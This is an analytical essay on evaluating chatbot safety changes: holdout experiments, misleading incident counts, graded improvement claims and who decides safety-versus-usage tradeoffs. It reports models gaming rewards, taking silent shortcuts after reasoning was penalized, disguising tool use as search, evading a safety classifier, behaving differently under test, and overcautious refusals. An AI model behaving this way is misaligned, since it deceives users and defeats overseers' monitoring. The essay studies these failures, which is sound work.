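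In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more. The gap in attachment widened instead. Averaged over the month, people with the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

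A company that tested warmth for a week would therefore measure its appeal when it was near its highest and its effect on attachment when it was near its lowest. People responded most strongly to a moderately warm setting, not the warmest. The median model released in 2025 scored a little below that setting on the researchers' scale, so a company that made its chatbot slightly warmer might well move it closer to the strongest response.

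Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer rather than a colder version, one more person showed this pattern. The evidence for this estimate is weaker than the evidence for the averages, because it depends on how the researchers classified each person's trend. The trial paid people to come back each day, so it can't show how warmth affects return visits. Because it compared warm with cold, it also doesn't directly show the effect of making an ordinary chatbot a little warmer.

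### Why holdouts are hard to keep running

People don't drop out of long experiments at random. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the OpenAI and MIT trial, 981 completed it. The researchers excluded people who missed three days in a row, wrote too little or used the wrong mode, and the version people had could affect all three. In the British trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the end, and dropout did not differ between groups, which makes its comparisons more trustworthy. Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, an earlier week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), had a control group without a chatbot. Chatbot users were significantly less lonely than that group on four of the seven days, but the analysis covered only people who completed the week, and those the chatbot didn't help may have been more likely to quit.

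People can also leave a product holdout by opening a new account, which will usually have the new version. If a fifth of the holdout has moved to accounts with the router by month six, the measured effect will be about a fifth too small. New users also keep arriving, so a holdout drawn in January may no longer resemble the user base in December unless the lab adds some of them, as Facebook does by assigning people when they sign up.

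Long holdouts are harder to run for chatbots when they require keeping an old model in service. Twitter could easily keep showing posts in date order, but an old language model takes up expensive hardware and needs its own security fixes. Users held on it would also miss a year of improvements unrelated to safety. The lab can avoid this for the router by updating the underlying models in both groups and withholding only the switching between models. The comparison then measures the router's benefit over a default model that may itself be improving, which is what the lab needs to know when deciding whether to keep the router. A refusal habit that comes from training can't be withheld separately from the model, so a long holdout may be impossible.

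### What a holdout costs the people in it

A holdout can be small and still be informative about a strong restriction. If nearly everyone has the router, almost all the statistical noise comes from the small group without it. Let $p$ be the share of flagged users who are harmed without the router and $r$ the fraction of that harm it prevents. With 80% power and two-sided 5% significance, the holdout needs

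$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(1-p)}{r^2p}$$

flagged users. The number of them whom the router would have spared is $n$ times $rp$:

$$\text{preventable harms}\approx\frac{7.85\,(1-p)}{r}$$

If 5% of flagged users get a bad reply and the router would halve that share, the lab needs about 600 flagged users in the holdout, or 60,000 accounts if it flags 1% of them. About 15 people will get a bad reply that the router would have prevented. If the router prevents only a fifth of bad replies, about 37 people will get one that it would have prevented.

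The number of preventable cases hardly depends on how rare the harm is, because a rarer harm requires a proportionally larger holdout. If the harm is a reply that breaks the guidelines, many people would accept 15 cases to learn whether the router works. If it is a suicide attempt, the same calculation gives about 15 preventable attempts, and a lab that expected this result could not justify the experiment.

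The argument for a control group is that the lab's expectations may be wrong. The cautious model might seem cold and drive people away when they most need an answer. Suppose the lab skips the holdout, flags 100,000 users, and the router raises the number of people harmed by a fifth instead of reducing it. At the same 5% rate, that is 1,000 extra people harmed, and the lab may never find out. The month-long trials give some reason for humility, since few people would have predicted that an engaging voice would be associated with less dependence than text.

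Waiting for certainty also harms users. OpenAI's break reminder stalled for months while colleagues disputed the evidence, leaving all users without it. A randomized test would have given the reminder to half its participants and produced better evidence.

The argument against withholding is strongest when the lab already has good reason to think that the protection works. For example, offline tests may show that it leads to far fewer dangerous replies. The people in the holdout then bear a risk for the benefit of others, and some of them can't protect themselves. They usually haven't agreed to it either. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. Participants in both month-long trials did give informed consent, and in the British one they could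 end any conversation with a "Report Harm" button, which they used only for technical problems.

Medicine has a similar debate about trials that compare small variations in ordinary care. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that some people consider these trials quality improvement rather than research, and that there is a push to run some of them without ethical approval. Testing a new button color would count as quality improvement, but a six-month test of how a chatbot answers suicidal people would not.

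Public discomfort is weaker evidence against an experiment than it may seem. According to the health communication overview, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people object to randomized comparisons of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone, and even when nobody knows which is better. They call this the A/B illusion. If releasing the router to all users and releasing it to none would both be acceptable, it is hard to see why giving it to a random half is worse. But this argument requires both options to be acceptable. Once the lab has strong evidence that the default model gives dangerous advice, leaving everyone with it would also be wrong, so objections to the control group are not examples of the illusion.

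### Ways to withhold less

A lab can usually learn a good deal without leaving people unprotected for months. The options differ in who goes without the router and for how long:

| Design | Who goes without the router | What the lab can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout in random order | Later groups, for a few weeks | The full effect of many months without it |
| Small holdout with stopping rules | About 1% of accounts, for months at most | Small effects and effects on small groups |
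| Holdout that excludes minors | Adults only | How the router affects teenagers |
| Comparison of two protections | Nobody | Whether either is better than none |

A staggered rollout is easiest to defend when the lab can't serve the cautious model to everyone at once. Some users have to wait, and a random order is at least as fair as any other. The lab can then adapt Google's later period by turning the router on for both groups. If the people who waited are still more dependent on the chatbot three months later, their earlier exposure to the default model probably caused it. Nobody goes without the router during those three months. However, a short wait may have had too little effect to detect.

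For a small holdout, the lab should fix an end date and decide in advance which results would end it sooner. It should give everyone the router if the router is clearly better, and switch it off for everyone if it is clearly worse. Stopping at the first convincing result tends to exaggerate the benefit, but this is acceptable when the holdout withholds a protection. If a reviewer sees that someone in the holdout is in immediate danger, the lab should give that person the cautious model at once, but still count them in their original group in the analysis.

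Excluding minors removes the people from whom it is hardest to justify withholding a protection, but the lab then has to guess whether results for adults apply to them. Some teenagers will also be included by mistake, because a system that estimates age will take them for adults. For minors, comparing two protections is more defensible than withholding one, provided that experts disagree about which is better. For example, one group could get the router and the other the default model with a prominent crisis line and stricter rules.

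The ethical problem largely reverses when a company loosens a restriction, because the holdout keeps the old protection and everyone else takes the new risk. For example, a lab that relaxes its rules on romantic roleplay could leave 1% of users under the old rules for a year and compare dependence and loneliness in the two groups. People in the holdout miss out on some freedom, but they are no less protected than before, so companies have much less excuse for not running long holdouts in these cases.

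The lab has good reason to expect the router to reduce bad replies, and is mainly unsure whether people will leave. That uncertainty justifies a random rollout to adults over several weeks, but not a year-long holdout of people in distress.

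## Does a fall in visible incidents mean that the model behaves better?

Suppose the lab releases the router to everyone, and complaints about how the chatbot treats people in distress fall by more than half over the next six months. The chatbot may be behaving better, but complaints also fall when the press loses interest or the unhappiest users leave, and classifier flags fall when a model learns to avoid whatever the classifier detects.

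### Reports, flags, prevalence and propensity

Some harmful replies become reported incidents because a user complains, sues or talks to a journalist. A classifier flags others. Many do neither, so the lab has to estimate their prevalence from a random sample. It also needs to know the model's propensity, meaning how often the model would give a harmful reply if a certain situation arose. Let $N$ be the number of conversations, $e$ the share in which the situation arises, and $f$ the propensity. Leaving aside false alarms,

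$$\text{prevalence}=ef \qquad \text{flags}=Nefs \qquad \text{reports}=Nefr$$

where $s$ is the share of harmful replies that the classifier catches and $r$ is the share that anyone reports. Flags and reports can fall because of a change in $e$, $s$ or $r$ while $f$ stays the same.

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, 10,000 of them with a person in crisis. Over the next few months, a fifth of the people in crisis stop using it. The model starts adding a hotline number to its replies, which the classifier wrongly counts as a sign of a good answer. The press also loses interest, so fewer people complain.

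| Per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 10 | 4 | −60% |
| Flagged conversations | 300 | 120 | −60% |
| Harmful replies (prevalence) | 500 | 400 | −20% |
| Harmful replies per crisis conversation (propensity) | 5% | 5% | None |

The company could truthfully announce that incidents had fallen by 60%, from 10 to 4. Even without the other changes, the reports would be weak evidence that the model behaves better, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

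Prevalence matters most for assessing current harm, but propensity matters more when the company is about to change who uses the model. If the company opened the chatbot to teenagers and crisis conversations became five times as common, harmful replies would rise from 400 to 2,000 a month even if the model stayed the same.

Reports can also rise while a model improves. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that a California court had coordinated a number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Lawsuits usually come long after the events they describe, so an increase in them is poor evidence about the current model.

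### How the counts can fall without better behavior

The quickest response to an embarrassing screenshot is to train the model to refuse that request. Anyone who retries it then gets a refusal, and the reports stop, but someone who rewords the request may still get the old reply. In the earlier experiment with a simulated therapy chatbot, adding safety examples to the training data likewise improved scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

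A lab can also lower the number of flags by training the model against the classifier that produces them. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful replies and the classifier flags 80. Training removes 32 of these and teaches the model to word another 40 so that the classifier misses them. The number of flags falls by 90%, to 8, but the model still gives 68 harmful replies. The classifier now catches about 12% of harmful replies instead of 80%, so the lab can't correct its count using the share it measured before training.

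Good results on one kind of test may not carry over to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks in which it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well on chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent using tools to carry out tasks.

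A grader that checks mainly for a referral would pass a reply that shows a crisis banner with a hotline number and then agrees that the neighbors are reading the user's thoughts. The banner may still help some people, so the lab should grade the referral separately from the rest of the reply.

Filters and routers can reduce harm without changing how the model tends to behave. When OpenAI's router sends a distressed person's message to another model, the first model would still give its old reply to anyone the classifier missed. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes replies more cautious about subjects such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay, and users without the setting don't get that extra caution. A company can reasonably say that these measures make its product safer, but not that they make the model safer. If the people most at risk stop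 using the product, their incidents also stop appearing in the company's records.

### When Google penalized a model's written reasoning

Training can remove the evidence of a behavior without removing the behavior, as happened by accident at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

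Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% fall was in how often hacking-related words appeared, not in the number of shortcuts. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. If shortcuts themselves also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, hacking-related words stayed about equally common throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

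If a chatbot company trains its model on flags or complaints, a fall in them is likewise much weaker evidence of better behavior. But the analogy is limited, because Google's penalty acted directly on the text that researchers were using as evidence, in a small run that was not part of any production model. Complaints come from people, whom the company doesn't train, so a model can't suppress them as easily, although a flattering one might reduce them somewhat. Counting incidents without training on them doesn't change the model. Shortcuts also probably became more common in Google's run because they still earned a reward. Hiding harmful replies doesn't make a model produce more of them unless something else in the training rewards them, as thumbs ratings rewarded flattery.

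### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator and presented this as a search, which users were unlikely to report. OpenAI called this calculator hacking, and it made up most of the model's deceptive behavior after release. Jayjader, a user of the forum Lemmy, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a training bug caused the behavior by rewarding superficial use of web tools.

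Users who got the right answer had no reason to complain or press thumbs-down, and those who saw that the model had searched the web might even have trusted the answer more. The habit would have shown up in usage data as more frequent searching, which a product team could easily have mistaken for diligence. A model with this habit would probably have passed an A/B test judged on return visits and ratings.

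OpenAI found calculator hacking in ChatGPT traffic, but the audit in its Deployment Simulation would have caught it before release. GPT-5.1 showed the behavior when it replied to earlier conversations, though nobody had chosen those conversations to provoke it.

The habit continued after it was discovered. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, three releases after GPT-5. The rate after release was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without also checking live traffic, OpenAI could have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared.

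### Who graded OpenAI's 65–80% improvement?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80% in live traffic. The company also published results from automated graders and clinicians. The table shows the automated scores converted into reductions in failures.

| Area | Live traffic | Automated graders, difficult conversations | Clinicians, difficult conversations |
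|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related signs | −65% | −89% | −39% (677 in sample) |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −61% | −52% (630) |
| Emotional reliance | About −80% | −94% | −42% (507) |
| Compared with | August GPT-5 | August GPT-5 | GPT-4o |

OpenAI did not say how many live replies were graded, or who or what graded them. For self-harm, it attributed the reduction to "additional safeguards" as well as to the improved model, so the figure reflects the whole product. For all three areas, it used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so a reply that followed the guides but still harmed someone would count as an improvement.

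The test conversations also favored the new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Imagine two equally good models that each fail in 100 of 1,000 conversations, with 40 of the failures in common. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 60%. This may explain part of the 89% and 94% reductions. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, failures fell by 47% and 44%. (The update was also aimed mainly at the newer areas, so a larger improvement there is not surprising.)

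The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence in the table because they don't depend on an automated grader. But the 39–52% improvement the clinicians found in the update is relative to GPT-4o, an older model. If the August version of GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o, they would have found a smaller improvement over that version. The clinicians also weren't fully independent, because they were among more than 170 who had helped OpenAI with the work, some by writing ideal replies to mental health prompts.

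The update very probably improved ChatGPT's replies, since every measure moved in the same direction. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and the 65–80% figure is not a reliable measure of how much the model's propensity changed.

### Long conversations and teenagers

OpenAI also said in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Four months later, it announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others.

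A model that already succeeds 95% of the time can't succeed 50% more often. Either the May test was much harder than the October one, or OpenAI meant that failures had fallen by half. Either way, readers can't combine the two figures to tell how much the model has improved. The May results also come from internal tests, which used conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. In Transluce's independent test, newer models were much better at handling obvious crises but still unreliable in ambiguous ones, which supports part of OpenAI's account.

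An outside test of ChatGPT's safety for teenagers was more critical. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. The institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18. It used more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, instructions and classifiers, not a separate model, so the institute was largely testing added safety restrictions.

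Some of the protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought it should have made, and some protections had become worse. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch, adds that the teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep people talking, but still used other language to invite them to stay, even in a crisis. A company that counted only follow-up questions would have recorded a success and missed the other invitations.

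The alerts to parents show that a count of visible incidents can be unreliable. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that had weeks of sensitive conversations. If many families opened new accounts, the number of alerts per teenager could fall even though the teenagers were in just as much trouble. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13, so a measure limited to teen accounts would miss some teenagers.

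OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. The institute also used a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so it could not separate the effect of the teen settings from that of the new model versions OpenAI also released in August. It tested before GPT-6 Luna reached free users in October. The institute discloses funding from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it has full control over its results.

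None of this directly contradicts the 65–80% claim, because the institute tested a different version a year later with its own prompts. A product can miss a quarter of crisis referrals and still be far better than it used to be. But a parent deciding whether a child should use ChatGPT needs to know how often it still fails, and OpenAI's percentages don't show that.

### How to check whether the behavior has changed

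A lab should grade random samples of conversations from before and after a change, and report failures as a share of the conversations in which the relevant situation arose. That rate won't fall just because distressed people leave, unless those with the most difficult conversations leave first. The sample may still miss some of the people who matter most. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats from their simulation study, and someone ashamed of a question might well choose a Temporary Chat.

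The lab also needs at least one grader that it never uses for training or for routinely choosing between versions. If engineers try 20 equally good versions and keep the one with the highest score, the winner will on average score almost two standard errors above its true level by luck alone. Even a separate grader will probably miss any harm that the guidelines don't mention.

To measure the model's own propensity to fail, the lab has to test it with the filters and router switched off, then test the whole product for comparison. Suppose the default model fails in 5% of crisis conversations both before and after the release, while the whole product now fails in 2.5%. The entire improvement then comes from the router, and anyone its classifier misses is no safer than before. But models can often distinguish tests from real use, so a low failure rate in an obvious test may not hold in ordinary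 conversations.

Fresh audits can find behaviors that are not on anyone's list, and outsiders can run some of them. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. An outside auditor could therefore notice a very large increase in some behavior, but not a modest one. Some audits also depend on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI warns that they may miss misbehavior if future models reason less openly. A penalty like Google's could make less open reasoning more likely.

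Grading conversations, even perfectly, can't show whether the person got help. With users' consent, the lab could contact flagged users a month later and ask whether they had spoken to anyone, whether they felt better, and whether they regretted following the chatbot's advice. Many people would have recovered anyway, so the answers are most useful if the lab released the router to users in random order.

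### Incidents as early warnings

Reported incidents are a poor measure of how common a harm is, but they are often the first sign that it exists. Users who posted GPT-4o's absurd praise exposed a problem that OpenAI had no metric for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model built for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures, changed the training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

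OpenAI reported that improving the model's results on these new evaluations also led to safer behavior in real use. Although the company was assessing its own fix, the result is a reason not to assume that every fix prompted by an incident is superficial.

A lab can test whether a fix works beyond the original prompt. After a serious incident, it can write many variations on the conversation and withhold half of them from the engineers who make the fix. If the model improves only on the half they saw, the fix has not solved the wider problem. The lab should also search past conversations for similar cases, because a single report may describe a rare accident or something that happened to hundreds of people, only one of whom complained.

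## Who should decide when a safety change lowers usage, and by what rule?

An experiment may show both that a safety restriction works and that people use the product less because of it. Someone then has to decide which result matters more. Leaked documents and employees' accounts show fairly clearly how Facebook chose. The public evidence on Microsoft and OpenAI shows what they changed but reveals much less about why.

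### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

Facebook surveyed users about whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be called bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a team then trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad and show those posts lower in the feed. In the first test, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often, which lowered sessions, a metric executives watched closely. An internal summary described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. Objectionable posts were more common in the feed than in the first test, but sessions held steady, and Facebook approved this version.

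The reporters give no figures for either effect, so the second version may have been a fair compromise. But a team that adjusts a restriction until usage stops falling will tend to leave the most engaging harmful posts unrestricted. Facebook's spokesman told the reporters that no change to the feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", but usage could still have been the deciding reason among several.

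In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a score that gave one point for a like and 30 for a significant comment. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as better for users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents showing that the company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other engagement.

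By 2020, Facebook's integrity team wanted to remove a boost for posts likely to be reshared through long chains. The change had reduced the spread of false content in early tests on civic and health posts, and Facebook had already adopted it for those subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more broadly. But he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", referring to meaningful social interactions, a metric that Facebook had introduced partly for users' benefit.

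### Bing's chat limits

The chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023 made threats in long conversations and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Microsoft soon capped the number of turns in a chat (a turn is one question and one reply), then relaxed the cap in steps.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day | Reason Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 | Long chats confused the model |
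| Five days later | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats |
| February 24 | Unchanged | 100 | Part of a planned increase |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Progress with "quality of experience" |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | None |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | None |

The first two steps come from Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* and *The new Bing and Edge*. The later ones come from Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023) and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

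Microsoft defended the original cap with usage data. Most people found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures show that the cap would inconvenience few people. But the model had misbehaved in long chats, so Microsoft needed safety data from those chats.

Microsoft did have a way to collect it. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), software simulated a user in conversations designed to provoke harmful replies, GPT-4 graded them, and the company updated these measurements whenever it changed a safeguard. Loosening a restriction in small steps, and measuring again before each one, is a good procedure. But the announcements don't give the rate of bad replies at any chat length. By June, Microsoft may have fixed the model, or may have accepted more risk because users wanted longer chats.

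### ChatGPT after August 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which was more validating. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, after what Platformer called the largest user backlash in the company's history.

That autumn, second-hand reports appeared that OpenAI's safety restrictions were reducing ChatGPT usage. BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December* relays a report that OpenAI had told investors that time spent in the app fell slightly after the company began restricting content in August. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025) attributes the statement to the finance chief, Sarah Friar, citing someone on a private call.

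Even if Friar said this, a fall after the restrictions is weak evidence that they caused it. OpenAI also changed the default model's tone that month, and competition was growing. Between August and November, monthly users of Google's Gemini rose by about 30% and ChatGPT's by 5%, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. A holdout would have helped separate these causes. If OpenAI had one, it hasn't published the result.

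In October, Nick Turley declared the "Code Orange" because of competition. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the message, which linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by year's end. The reporters also write that Turley said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. This is the closest the public record comes to linking safety with lost usage inside OpenAI, though "safer" may be the reporters' word rather than Turley's.

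OpenAI then loosened some of its restrictions. Sam Altman said in October that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which gave fewer refusals, caveats and moralizing introductions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) cites users' complaints as the reason and gives a persuasive example. When asked to help calculate the path of an arrow over a very long distance, the previous model began with a lengthy explanation of what it would not do, while the new one asked for the bow's draw weight and the arrow's speed. OpenAI published percentages for the drop in factual errors, but said only that unnecessary refusals had fallen "significantly". The new model did worse than the previous one on difficult conversations about self-harm.

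Several commentators concluded that OpenAI was putting growth first. *OpenAI is a normal company now* (Platformer, 2025), by a columnist whose partner works at Anthropic, argued that making ChatGPT less flattering had reduced engagement and that people who favored growth were increasingly winning internal arguments. An outside commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the adult content might be an attempt to hold on to market share. These inferences are plausible, but no published document shows that OpenAI removed caveats to raise usage. The deadline for the 5% goal had also passed by the time GPT-5.3 Instant came out.

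Other decisions fit the growth explanation less well. OpenAI retreated from the erotica plan in March 2026. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that the company was turning toward business customers and had struggled in testing to keep out references to bestiality and incest.

OpenAI also retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite protests from users who found its successors cold. Altman had said that the number of people using the model would help determine when to retire it. By then, 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal because most users couldn't select it. If 5% of users could, about 2% of them did so each day. The percentage also didn't measure how attached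 those people were, which mattered more for deciding how to withdraw the model safely.

### Three rules applied to the router

Suppose the lab in the router example tests its router on adults, with 120,000 flagged users in each group, and gets these invented results:

- The share of flagged users who get a bad reply falls from 5.0% to 2.5%, so the router spares about 3,000 people.
- Return visits in the following week fall from 60.0% to 58.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to −0.8 points. About 1,440 fewer people come back.
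- Graders estimate that 30% of the flagged users, or 36,000 people, were not in distress.
- A button lets users switch back to the default model. About 10,800 press it, 9,000 of whom were not in distress.

Under one rule, decision-makers can consider usage metrics, but a drop in usage can't block a safety change by itself. Supporters of this rule can argue that return visits don't show whether users are satisfied or dependent, and that evidence against a restriction usually arrives before evidence for it, because usage falls before harm can be measured. The company also earns money from usage, which makes it a poor judge of how much usage to give up.

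Supporters of this rule would still have graders read conversations from the people who left, and evidence that the cautious model had harmed them could stop the release. Otherwise, the lab would release the router. The rule's weakness is that restrictions can pile up, each with a drawback too small to count as harm.

Another rule sets in advance how much usefulness the lab will give up for a given reduction in harm. A chatbot that refused every request would never give a harmful reply, so every lab already accepts some risk in return for usefulness. Writing the number down makes the lab treat similar cases alike and lets other people criticize it. It also prevents managers from lowering the value they place on safety after an experiment shows a large drop in usage.

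Suppose the lab had decided to accept at most ten false alarms for each person spared a bad reply. The result is 12 to 1, so the lab holds the router back and makes the classifier more selective. This decision depends heavily on what the lab chose to count. If it had decided beforehand to leave out people who switched back, the ratio would be 9 to 1 and the router would pass. The router would also pass if the lab had counted each lost user as equal to one person spared a bad reply, because 1,440 users were lost and 3,000 people were spared.

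The remaining rule gives weight to what adults do rather than what they say they want. In 2020, some OpenAI employees objected to letting the companion app Replika use the company's technology, and others answered that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that Altman defended the erotica plan in similar terms, saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Users also know things about their own lives that graders can't see in a transcript. Overcaution does harm too. For example, someone who asks about a safe dose of a medicine and gets a hotline number may turn to a worse source for the answer.

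But not every choice shows what a person wants. The farewell teasers kept people chatting without making the chat more enjoyable. Two months before announcing the erotica plan, Altman told an interviewer that some features could "juice growth" and still conflict with OpenAI's aims for ChatGPT, according to The Information. A careful supporter of this rule would therefore rely on choices that people make knowingly, such as pressing a clearly labeled button. The lab would release the router and keep the button. Some of the 1,800 people in distress who switched back would then get a bad reply that the cautious model would have avoided.

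| Rule | Deciding result | Verdict on the router |
|---|---|---|
| Usage informs but never vetoes | Half as many people get bad replies | Release |
| Price fixed in advance | 12 false alarms per person spared, limit 10 | Hold back and improve the classifier |
| Adults' choices count | 10,800 people switched back | Release with the button |
| Ordinary usage guardrail | Return visits down 1.2 points, margin 0.5 | Block |

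The last row shows what would happen if the lab sent the router through its normal release process. None of the three rules blocks the router because of return visits. The rules differ in how they treat the 36,000 people whom the classifier flagged by mistake, and how much the router inconveniences those people is a better question than how much it reduces visits. For this router, keeping the button seems right for most adults, because it lets them correct false alarms easily. The lab could remove the button when a message contains an explicit suicide plan, since a choice made at that moment is weak evidence of what the person would want a week later.

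### Who should hold the veto?

Product teams know the chatbot best and can fix a bad restriction quickly, but they usually have usage targets. A manager who has to raise daily users by 5% is not a neutral judge of a router that reduces return visits. OpenAI still faced this pressure in April 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed its own targets for new users and revenue (quoted in Media, Ads + Commerce).

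A separate safety authority has the opposite bias, toward restricting too much, because people blame it for a death but rarely for a thousand unhelpful answers. A lab can reduce this bias by also holding it responsible for false refusals. The authority should be able to block any loosening that breaches a safety margin. The product team should be able to demand a narrower version of a new restriction if it can show that users are getting worse answers, but a fall in usage alone should not be enough.

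The chief executive will probably keep the power to overrule both, as Zuckerberg did. That is easier to accept if the chief executive has to send a written reason to board members who don't manage the product. Two people told Roose and colleagues that Facebook's policy executives had vetoed a tool for notifying users who had interacted with false news, because it would mostly have notified people who shared right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this and said the tool had worked less well than hoped. Without a written reason, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

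Reviewers who test a model by hand also need some power to block a change, since OpenAI's testers noticed flattery in April 2025 that did not show up in its metrics. The block should be temporary, perhaps a week, because a permanent veto would give too much weight to one person's taste. During that time, graders would count the behavior that worried the reviewers, and the block would lapse if they found no increase. Over a year or two, the lab would also learn how often its reviewers' worries are justified.

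### What outsiders can check

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their announced work covers how models behave in training and internal use, and the systems that monitor those models. It does not include A/B tests of ChatGPT or the rules for releasing a change, so the assessors would not ordinarily learn whether a fall in return visits had stopped a safety restriction.

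The terms are also narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations for behaviors such as deception and manipulation. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI.

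Some of the terms do protect the assessors' independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which access requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, forbid redacting a finding only because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently.

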